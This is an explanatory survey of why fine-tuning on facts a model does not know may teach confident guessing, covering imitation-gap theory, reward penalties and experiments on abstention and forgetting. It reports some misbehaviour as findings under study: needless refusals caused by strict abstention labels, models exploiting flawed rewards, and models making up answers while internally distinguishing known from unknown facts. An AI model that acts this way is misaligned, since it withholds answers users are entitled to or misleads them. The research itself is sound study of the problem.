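Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have studied the same problem, because their teachers often have information that the student will lack, such as a full map of a building. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's. They prove that the best imitator follows

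$$\pi^{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(s)\mid f(s)=o\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the full situation and $o=f(s)$ is the part of it that the student can see. The student averages the teacher's behaviour over everything it can't see, which is Gao's sum in different notation.

One of their examples has a row of doors, say four. The first opens with a fixed code and earns 1 point. The other three have no lock. Opening one of them earns 2 points, opening either of the others loses 2, and the winning door changes at random every round. The teacher can see the winning door and always opens it. A student who can't see it would do best to learn the code and collect 1 point each round. Imitation instead teaches the student to pick one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average loss of two-thirds of a point. The coded door represents "I don't know", a safe option that the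 teacher never needed and so never demonstrated.

In another example, a goal lies at one end of a corridor. The teacher sees it and walks straight there. A short-sighted student should go to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but a student trained to imitate the teacher steps left or right at random until it happens to come near an end. Gao similarly worries that language models will fail to ask for information because the people they imitate already had it.

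Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a version for language models that learn to match a teacher's token probabilities. Let $x$ be everything the student can see, including the answer so far, let $z$ be the teacher's extra material, and let $a$ be the next token. The best student $p$ is again the average of the teacher's distributions $q$, and the loss that remains is

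$$\min_p\,\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x,z)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]=I(a;z\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, a measure of how much the hidden material reveals about the next token. Training cannot remove this loss while the material stays hidden. The student's distribution also has at least as much entropy as the teacher's has on average. If the teacher always knows the year of death and the student has the model's spread of guesses about Wrenfield, the remaining loss on the year is about 2.2 nats.

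Errors can also build on one another within an answer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole round. The expert knows which one. The learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull, and an off-policy learner estimates the correct lever $c$ from the pulls $a_i$ and the feedback $o_i$ so far as

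$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid\text{history})\propto p(c)\prod_i \pi^{\text{expert}}(a_i\mid c)\;p(o_i\mid c,a_i)$$

The factor $\pi^{\text{expert}}$ is correct if the expert chose the levers, but if the learner chose them, including it treats the learner's own guesses as evidence from the expert. In some settings, the learner pulled a random lever and then repeated it for 2,000 steps regardless of the feedback, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. As a result, it was right in only a fifth of rounds. An on-policy learner, which omits the factor, matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

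A language model can treat its own earlier guess as fact. Once it has guessed that Wrenfield died in 1868, it may calculate an age at death as though the date came from a reference book. Schulman lists continuing an earlier mistake as one source of hallucination.

Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy imitators eventually do as well as the expert on average, but only when experience reveals the hidden information and early mistakes are recoverable. Off-policy imitators get a weaker guarantee in which early errors keep counting, and for some problems no better guarantee is possible. Neither of the two on-policy conditions is safe to assume for factual questions. A conversation about Wrenfield won't reveal the year of death unless the model has a search tool or the user supplies the year, and the model can't correct a wrong date after the user has read it and left.

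The theory of the imitation gap therefore proves that the student guesses if it is flexible enough to represent the average, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the hidden information stays hidden. The last condition is doubtful for facts. Wrenfield's year of death is always 1871, so the student can learn it from repeated examples, just as it would learn the winning door if the door didn't change every round.

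### Testing the premises

Few people would dispute that writers know things a model doesn't. Becker and colleagues estimate that this is the case for about a fifth of factual claims.

The second premise describes how developers usually collect data, not a permanent limit. A developer can quiz the model before training, as SLiCK does, and the result is imperfect but much better than nothing. Gao also considers putting everything the writer knows into the prompt. This would work in principle, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge to write it all down, and the model gives no sign when something is missing. Schulman holds that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions, and his proposed cure depends on this. If he is right, developers can use the same estimates when choosing targets, which weakens the second premise.

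The third premise follows from the SFT loss, which pushes hardest on whatever the model finds least probable, unknown claims included.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth. Goldberg says that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may do one of two things. It may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. He says that the argument "provably holds", but describing these two outcomes doesn't prove which one occurs, or how often. He also leaves out a third possibility. If the model has the fact stored but can't normally recall it, as with the Volvo bus, training on the answer might teach it to retrieve stored facts better.

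A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that Schulman's account fits only a limited kind of fine-tuning. Schulman treats the pretrained model as a store of facts and SFT as learning a function that reads from it. That makes sense if training adjusts only the last layers of the network. When training updates all the weights, the commenter argued, the model stores the new fact as well as learning to state it. SFT would then be more pretraining, which people don't generally claim teaches models to lie.

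There are two good replies. The first is that memorizing the facts in the training set doesn't help the model with facts outside it. Even if the model learns "Solo" perfectly, a user will ask about some other film. In training, the model met each unfamiliar question before it knew the answer, and what it learned to do then is what matters for the next unfamiliar question.

The other reply is that pretraining also teaches confident guessing. Gao regards prompting GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as large-scale behaviour cloning, since the model imitates millions of writers who each knew things it didn't, and points to the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as the result. This answers the commenter but also weakens the argument, because if a pretrained model already imitates other people's confidence when it guesses, SFT can't be the origin of the habit. Only experiments can show whether SFT strengthens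 the habit, leaves it unchanged or, with careful enough targets, weakens it.

The fifth premise depends on the targets' tone as well as on knowledge. The argument predicts confident guessing only because most targets are confident. A model that imitates contractors who write "my source gives 1871, though I haven't checked it" will guess in that tentative tone.

### The InstructGPT objection

Another commenter on Goldberg's essay thought that existing evidence contradicted the argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The team trained GPT-3 with SFT on about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model. A chart in the paper shows that the SFT models hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models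 that went on to reinforcement learning. If SFT teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this, the SFT models should have hallucinated more than both.

However, the chart is weak evidence about recalled facts, because the labellers recorded hallucinations only on "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising a document, where an answer should use only information from the input. On those tasks the final models made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. A contractor summarising a document has nearly the same information as a model reading it, so the imitation gap is small and Gao's argument gives no reason to expect SFT to do harm. Goldberg explicitly limits his claim to questions that a model must answer from memory.

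The comparison with reinforcement learning also has problems. A third commenter noted that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that in the paper's breakdown SFT did better on hallucination only for the largest model, by a small margin. Another problem is that the reward came from people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting the training data and truthfulness only in the final evaluation, so the training never clearly penalized made-up claims.

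They also tested the models on TruthfulQA and found small but significant gains over GPT-3 for most of the models trained with reinforcement learning. When a prompt told these models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, they leaned towards truthful but uninformative answers, which GPT-3 did less well. So the training hadn't destroyed their ability to withhold an answer. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model resists popular myths, which is a different skill from recalling an obscure date. The paper also doesn't claim to measure honesty.

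The objection refutes the claim that SFT makes models hallucinate in general. It leaves open the narrower claim that training on targets containing facts the model doesn't know makes it hallucinate when it answers questions from memory, though there was little direct evidence for this in 2023.

### When the model knows more than the writer

The derivation also holds when the model knows more than the writer. With the numbers swapped, the writer knows 60 answers and the model knows those and 35 more. If the model can tell which questions the writer would have missed, perfect imitation means saying "I don't know" 40 times, and at least 35 of those statements are false. Gao expects such a model to gather information and then discard it to be as ignorant as the person it imitates. Schulman describes a related effect, in which a wrong answer in the training data teaches a model that knows the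 right answer to withhold it.

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an equivalent problem in robotics. A person guiding a robot's arm through a grasp may not see what the robot's sensors register, and so demonstrate a movement that is poor for the robot.

Gao considers it less dangerous to teach a model to withhold what it knows than to teach it to guess, though withholding wastes ability and may lead developers to underrate the model. It is also harder to notice, because it looks like modesty. One model can learn both errors if the writer of its training answers knows more than it does about medicine, say, and less about railways. Goldberg expects both from distillation. A student trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make up facts that only ChatGPT knew, and to abstain on questions that only the student could answer.

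### Would reinforcement learning remove the problem?

Schulman and Goldberg also propose a remedy, which is reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, Schulman thinks that SFT can teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so. The model has to learn that by trying answers and receiving scores, because the feedback then depends on what it knows. Goldberg argues that made-up answers are mostly wrong, so they score badly in the long run, and the model learns to rely on its knowledge or abstain. He uses "reinforcement learning" for any method in which an outside scorer judges the model's own answers, which is much broader than the usual meaning.

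Whether this works as an argument depends on the scores. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average, so the model should answer only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

In the example with 100 questions, the guesses are right a fifth of the time, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the penalty $c$ for a wrong answer is below 0.25. With no penalty, reinforcement learning favors making all 35 guesses. With $c=1$, each guess loses 0.6 points on average, so the model scores better by abstaining. Goldberg suggests roughly this kind of scoring, with a strong penalty for errors, and warns that it is hard to get right. The incentive for honesty comes from the penalty, so a developer who uses reinforcement learning without one may get more guessing.

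A suitable penalty also requires a scorer who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Schulman acknowledges that human raters often lack the information to check a claim and tend to approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right". The reward models of the time learned which of two answers people preferred, but not by how much, so they gave little help in deciding exactly when a doubtful answer is worth giving. Long answers that mix true and false claims make scoring even harder.

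A model that never says "I don't know" never earns a reward for saying it. Goldberg would therefore begin with some SFT on abstentions, and concedes that the model may then abstain too much. Weihs and colleagues make a similar point with the doors. An agent that begins by imitating the teacher does worse in later reinforcement learning than one that starts from scratch, because it must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. The problem is milder for language models, because "I don't know" is easier to find by chance than a long code.

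Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning is *required* is too strong, because it depends on the second premise, that nobody can find out what the model knows. A developer who can find out, even roughly, can write "I don't know" as the target for the 40 questions the model can't answer and use ordinary SFT. The targets would still depend on the model's own answers, and the need for that dependence is perhaps the more defensible part of the claim.

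Gao is more guarded. A calibrated agent gets the highest reward, so reinforcement learning pushes towards calibration, but it also pushes the model to exploit any flaw in the reward. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which is the same for a change that improves calibration as for any other change of equal size. Gao would prefer a penalty that is small for changes that fix calibration and large for all others, but leaves open how to build one.

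## Experiments on facts the model does not know

To test the argument about confident guessing, researchers need training sets that differ only in how much of their content the model already knows, or only in how they treat the content it doesn't know. Several teams have built such sets, nearly always from short questions with one right answer.

### A rising share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments on PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They took questions such as "Where was [person] born?" from the database Wikidata, and the model had to answer from memory. Every training set had 6,142 questions, with the same mix of 12 question types. The sets differed in the share of Unknown questions, meaning those the model had never answered correctly in 170 tries.

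No person, place or work appeared in both the training and the test questions, so memorising the training facts couldn't help on the test. When one trained model scored lower than another, it was mostly because it failed questions that the original model could answer. The team counts these failures as hallucinations, whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model reproduced every target, and training sets with more unknown examples led to lower accuracy on held-out questions.

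Over all the runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy fairly well ($R^2=0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. Learning an unknown example cost slightly more than learning a known one gained. The straight line is only an approximation, though. For a fully learned set that is half unknown it gives 36.4%, and the model scored 38.8%. For a set that is entirely unknown it gives 28.6%, and the model scored 25.8%. The harm may therefore grow faster than the line implies as the unknown share rises.

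The model also got worse at seven question types that were absent from training. For example, learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" made it worse at "Who founded Y?". The largest drop on these new types was 6 points, compared with 14 on the original types. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues interpret the same errors as forgetting.

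The experiment doesn't test the argument's most direct prediction. If asked when Wrenfield died, the model would guess both before and after training, because the main experiment's targets included no examples of declining to answer. The experiment instead measured lost accuracy on questions the model could have got right.

The pattern held at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. However, the team tested only one model, because sorting the questions alone required more than 15 million model answers. They recommend early stopping but caution that it may work less well when training covers many tasks and performance on them peaks at different times.

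### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at the questions a model can't answer. They suggest that a model in training has no useful link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, so it learns one response that does as well as possible on all the unfamiliar examples together:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

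Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. $P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. On a new question it doesn't recognise, the model should fall back on $P_{\text{unf}}$. For SFT, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar targets, much like the guesses of Gao's perfect imitator.

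The first experiment used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, trained on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

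They then used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and called a question unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. They compared three sets of targets:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
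- With the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The random set, which serves as a control, shows that training on abstentions teaches a model when to abstain only if they fall on questions that this model can't answer. The result is good evidence that a response learned on unfamiliar examples carries over to new unfamiliar ones. It also counts against Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain at the right time, since this was ordinary SFT.

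Reinforcement learning taught the model either to guess or to abstain on unfamiliar questions, depending on the scores. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points. It abstained when abstaining scored 0, which gave guessing a better expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%. On the trivia questions, both runs started from a model already trained to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, so neither had to discover abstention by chance.

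Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models trained to judge whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model later rated unfamiliar answers in general as correct, and if they were all wrong, it rated them as wrong.

A reward model that gives high scores to claims it can't check will train another model to make them. The team trained one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and another on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, all to prompts about people, books and films. Llama's answers about obscure subjects were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores, while the first scored them far too high. When each was used to train a Llama model with reinforcement learning, the two resulting models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained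 with the second reward model stated far fewer false ones. Training a reward model on another model's text can therefore lead to more false claims, even when the model being trained writes all of its own answers.

### "I don't know" as a target

Teams began adding abstentions to training sets in 2023. They ask the model every training question, check its answers, and write each target based on whether the answer was correct.

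*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the correct answer in every target and adds "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Targets for unknown questions therefore still contain the unknown fact, but with an accurate statement of the model's doubt. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replace the unknown answer with a stock refusal. For known questions, they use one of the model's own correct answers, so the refusals are the only target text the model didn't generate.

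*TruthRL* (2025), a more recent method, uses reinforcement learning, but its SFT baselines need the same kind of labels. The rules for making these labels differ greatly. The table gives the chance that each rule would count a question as known if the model answers it correctly 5% of the time, as with the year of Wrenfield's death, or half the time. The calculation treats the answers as independent samples.

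| Study | Rule for "known" | Right 5% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Its one answer is right | 5% | 50% |
| Cheng and colleagues | All 10 answers are right | About 0% | 0.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, basic method | At least 1 of 10 is right | 40% | 99.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | At least 6 of 12 are right | About 0% | 61% |
| *TruthRL* | At least 1 of 256 is right | About 100% | About 100% |

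The strictest rule, which counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten, led to many needless refusals. Cheng and colleagues used it to train Llama-2-7b-chat, which had hardly ever declined to answer. On 11,313 test questions, the SFT model answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% incorrectly. By the study's labels, it declined 46.2% justifiably and another 19.2% needlessly. Only 45% of the test questions counted as known, so the needless refusals made up about 43% of the questions that the model had earlier answered correctly every time. Adding DPO raised correct answers to 39.3% but lowered justified refusals to 38.6%.

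Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, the study can count a refusal as truthful even when the model had little reason to refuse. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time would fail the rule about two times in three.

Yang and colleagues got a milder result with the 13-billion-parameter version and a looser rule. The model trained with their basic method declined 9.9% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, and 47.7% of those that neither model answered correctly. A variant turned each of the ten samples into its own training example, so a question answered correctly nine times in ten got nine right answers and one refusal as targets. With this variant, the two rates rose to 15.9% and 67.7%. On a different question set, needless refusals reached 24.4%.

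The same study compares the abstaining model with an ordinary SFT model trained on the same 8,000 questions, but with the true answer wherever the basic method had a refusal. About a quarter of the ordinary model's targets were therefore answers it was unlikely to know. On 1,000 questions chosen because the original model answered them all correctly, the ordinary model scored 87.7% and the abstaining model 95.9%. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' finding with a different model and a more typical training run.

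Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabelling, on a training set where the model did not know half the facts. When they trained it on the true answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best epoch and got 61.8% of those right, and long training did not lower that accuracy. Compared with training on true answers, right answers at the best epoch fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

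R-Tuning's gains are less even. The main measure is average precision, which is high when a model assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons, by less than half a point in some and by 17 points in one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that have no answer because they rest on a false premise or an invented concept. R-Tuned models refused 87 to 99% of them, and ordinary SFT models refused 1 to 35%. The argument implies that ordinary SFT should make a model less willing to decline than its pretrained version. SFT lowered the refusal rate on all three question sets for the models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, but raised it on all three for the model with 7 billion. This is mixed support at best, and spotting a false premise is a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a date.

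If abstention labels work by matching what a model knows, labels made for another model should work badly. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models of the same size. Needless refusals rose from 19.2% of all test questions to 27.7% with Mistral's labels and 36.4% with Baichuan2's, at which point Llama was refusing about four-fifths of the questions it could answer. However, the borrowed sets also contained many "I don't know" labels, which would raise refusals on their own. Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels is better evidence that labels must fit the model, because it kept the number of "I don't know" labels equal. *KARL* (2026), another reinforcement-learning method, treats the need to probe every model afresh as a main weakness of teaching abstention by SFT.

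Researchers also disagree about how far abstention transfers. Zhang and colleagues call it a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later work in which abstention generalised poorly across subjects and models, and further fine-tuning eroded it.

The training labels may be wrong. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that a model can answer inconsistently because it has trouble expressing a fact it knows, in which case "I don't know" is a false target. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its labels from the model's internal beliefs to address both needless refusals and remaining hallucinations.

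### Facts at the edge of knowledge

A model sometimes gets many questions right and sometimes gets them wrong, which a simple split into known and unknown doesn't show. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the model on one SLiCK category at a time. The table gives accuracy at the best epoch and after 50 epochs, both on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones, which the original model reliably got right.

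| Trained only on | All questions, best epoch | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, best epoch | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on WeaklyKnown facts, which the model can produce only in occasional random samples, also reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, by about half as much as training on Unknown facts did. A filter that removes only facts the model never gets right would leave the WeaklyKnown ones in. MaybeKnown facts weren't the safest to train on, but they gave the best overall accuracy because the model got better at recalling other MaybeKnown facts.

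*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found a similar pattern in the LLaMA-3 family. With 1,920 training examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 12 points lower after training on the least mastered facts than after training on half-mastered ones. With 240 examples, the gap was about 8 points. Training on the best-mastered facts again worked poorly for recalling less familiar ones.

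Training on partly known facts can still make a model lose facts it knew. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two open models only on MaybeKnown questions and then sorted all the questions again. After training, Qwen2-7B's most probable answer was never right for 3,192 (9%) of the 34,426 questions it had always answered correctly. Random variation doesn't explain this, because no question fell that far when the team tested the untrained model twice. LLaMA3-8B lost only 1% in the same way. Qwen2's final accuracy also fell with longer training, from 32.7% after 10 epochs to 30.5% after 25, while PaLM 2-S's accuracy barely declined over 50.

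After training, Qwen2 also reliably gave correct answers to some 3,600 questions for which its most probable answer had always been wrong, although none of them was in the training set. No question improved that much when the untrained model was retested. This fits the idea that some training helps a model retrieve facts it already stores. Li and colleagues then added newly improved questions to a second round of training, but accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 33.8%, and more rounds did not raise it further.

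### Long answers and deliberate misstatement

For single-fact answers, these experiments are strong evidence that learning unknown facts makes a model less accurate on other questions, and that the training targets for unfamiliar questions affect how it responds to new ones. They are much weaker evidence about confidence. An answer such as "1868" has no tone, so scoring it can't show that the model has started to sound more confident.

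In a longer answer, a model can also leave out only the facts it doesn't know, which these tests don't allow. For example, it can describe Wrenfield's bridges and omit the year. Replacing a whole biography with "I don't know" would discard what the model does know, and Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning partly to avoid writing a tailored target for every prompt. Their longer test was still modest, with the first sentences of Wikipedia articles as SFT targets. Becker and colleagues cite later studies in which unknown facts also increased hallucination in long answers and in instruction data examined claim by claim.

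These experiments barely address deliberate misstatement. None puts the model under pressure to lie, and Yang and colleagues exclude lying by assuming that models generally give the right answer if they know it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) comes closest. After SFT on a set of trivia-style questions, a model made up answers more readily, yet a probe of its activations could still separate the questions it knew from those it didn't. After further training on honest answers, the model quickly began admitting ignorance again. SFT may therefore have damaged how the model reports ignorance more than how it detects it. But the model may not use the signal that the probe reads when it answers, so this result doesn't show that the model knowingly misleads anyone.

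## Does the model learn to guess, or forget what it knew?

Gekhman and colleagues attribute the lost answers to the model learning to answer without drawing on its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues compare this explanation with two others, using invented facts to tell them apart.

### Three explanations of the same errors

If the damage comes from a learned habit of guessing, as Schulman proposed, then training on answers the model doesn't know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. The damage should then depend on how many of these answers the model trains on, and hardly at all on their topics.

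If the network forgets old facts because it is running out of room for new ones, it should lose all kinds of old facts about equally, and it should lose more of them as the number of new facts grows.

If the cause is interference, new facts disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Training on facts about a town with an Italian-sounding name could make the model less accurate about Milan. Facts about things that resemble nothing else should do little harm, however many are added.

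Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Under the original guessing argument, fine-tuning would cause no such errors, because a perfect imitator still answers correctly whenever it knows the answer. So the experiments test the stronger claim that the habit of guessing spreads to questions the model could have answered from memory.

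### Learning new facts and losing old ones

The main experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. The team trained it on 8,000 questions that it always got right and 8,000 that it never got right, then tested it on other questions that it had always got right. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and scored 93% on the test. As it learned the unknown answers, its score fell to 78%, and the decline stopped once it had learned nearly all of them. A model trained only on known facts stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

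Accuracy fell more on facts that the small model had recalled only some of the time, from about 64% to 43%. But training only on known facts reduced accuracy on the most weakly known facts from 15–17% to 4–5%, while ordinary SFT on the mixed set left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy recall makes harder recall less likely.

They also tried training only part of the network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many facts. Training only the feed-forward layers gave results that matched ordinary SFT. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts, scored 95% on the known training questions and kept 93% on the test.

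This is evidence against the habit explanation. The attention-only model trained on the same 8,000 unknown answers, under the same pressure to produce them, and lost almost nothing. The damage tracked the number of new facts the model learned rather than the number it saw. In the larger models, though, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, so the team had to restrict training to one type of weight matrix within those layers.

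To let the model learn new facts without forgetting old ones, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and continued on the full mixture with a penalty for drifting away from the copy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{frozen}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\bigr]$$

The average runs over token positions in the training examples. The frozen copy isn't given the answer, unlike the teachers in some other kinds of self-distillation.

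A model can learn a fact while staying close to a frozen copy that hasn't learned it. With $\lambda=1$, the team's setting, the loss is lowest when the trained model halves every probability in the copy and adds the freed half to the target. This ignores a temperature adjustment that changes the exact figures. If the target is 1871, and the copy gave it a probability of 5% and 1868 a probability of 30%, the trained model gives them 52.5% and 15%. A test of the model's most probable answer would then count the fact as learned, even though every other answer keeps half its old probability. Ordinary SFT would push 1871 towards 100%.

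With this penalty, the model learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT. It finished at 91% on the test, about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. Penalties on changes to the weights helped much less, and the best of them reached 83%. Matching the frozen copy on only its 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as matching it on all of them, while matching it on 76 random tokens didn't help. The model's ranking of plausible answers seems to be what needs protecting.

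The evidence from realistic data is thinner. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, ordinary SFT finished 7.4 points below the best factual accuracy in any of the three runs, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. But that best score came from a single epoch of ordinary SFT. Measured from its starting point, ordinary SFT lost 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions.

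### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model which country various invented places are in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and the choice of countries were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts with each.

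Training on a million new facts about places with name-like labels lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. When the places were labeled with codes instead, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes made little difference. The losses stayed between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and at about 4 points for codes.

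The team then made two intermediate kinds of place name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like one with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
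|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Made wholly from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Limited capacity can't explain these results, since the model took in a million facts about codes almost without loss. The test was also far below any plausible limit. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need about a megabyte, while the model's weights take up about 3 gigabytes. Capacity could still matter when developers add far more information.

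The case against a learned habit is good but weaker. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city name, so it might learn to make up countries for codes and keep answering normally about cities. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that models can confine a response to certain kinds of input. A habit that carries over more easily to similar names would also produce the gradient in the table.

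Measurements inside the model suggest interference. Its representations of real places drifted by about 5% while it learned the question format, regardless of the type of name used. The drift then grew to about 11% with name-like places, but stayed near 5% with codes or with self-distillation on name-like places.

### The key-overlap account

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's factual memory as a matrix $W$. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The score of an answer is

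$$s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$, changes the scores for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y(x_{\text{old}})=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the key overlap. Suppose the keys have length 1 and a step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Bergadena by 1. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, the same step raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.7. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece overtakes Italy.

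With many new facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel, and what remains behaves like random noise. Its size grows with the square root of $S$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Forgetting is therefore more likely when $S$ is larger and less likely when the correct answer starts with a larger lead. That would also explain why partly known facts are more fragile.

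However, the formula doesn't fit the experiment's own results if the similarities in the table are the overlaps. A million codes would then give an $S$ of about 200,000, and 10,000 name-like places would give one of about 5,000, so the codes should do more damage. But the codes caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused one of 10.3. For the formula to predict the right order, the codes' true overlap would have to be less than a tenth of the name-like places'. That is possible, because measured similarities may include a large component that all the model's representations share. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and its derivation assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, which isn't true of places and countries. For now, the graded experiment is better evidence for interference than the formula is.

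### Forgotten facts that come back

Kaplan and colleagues allow that a model may stop giving a correct answer because interference has damaged its recall, even though the knowledge is still there. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this spurious forgetting.

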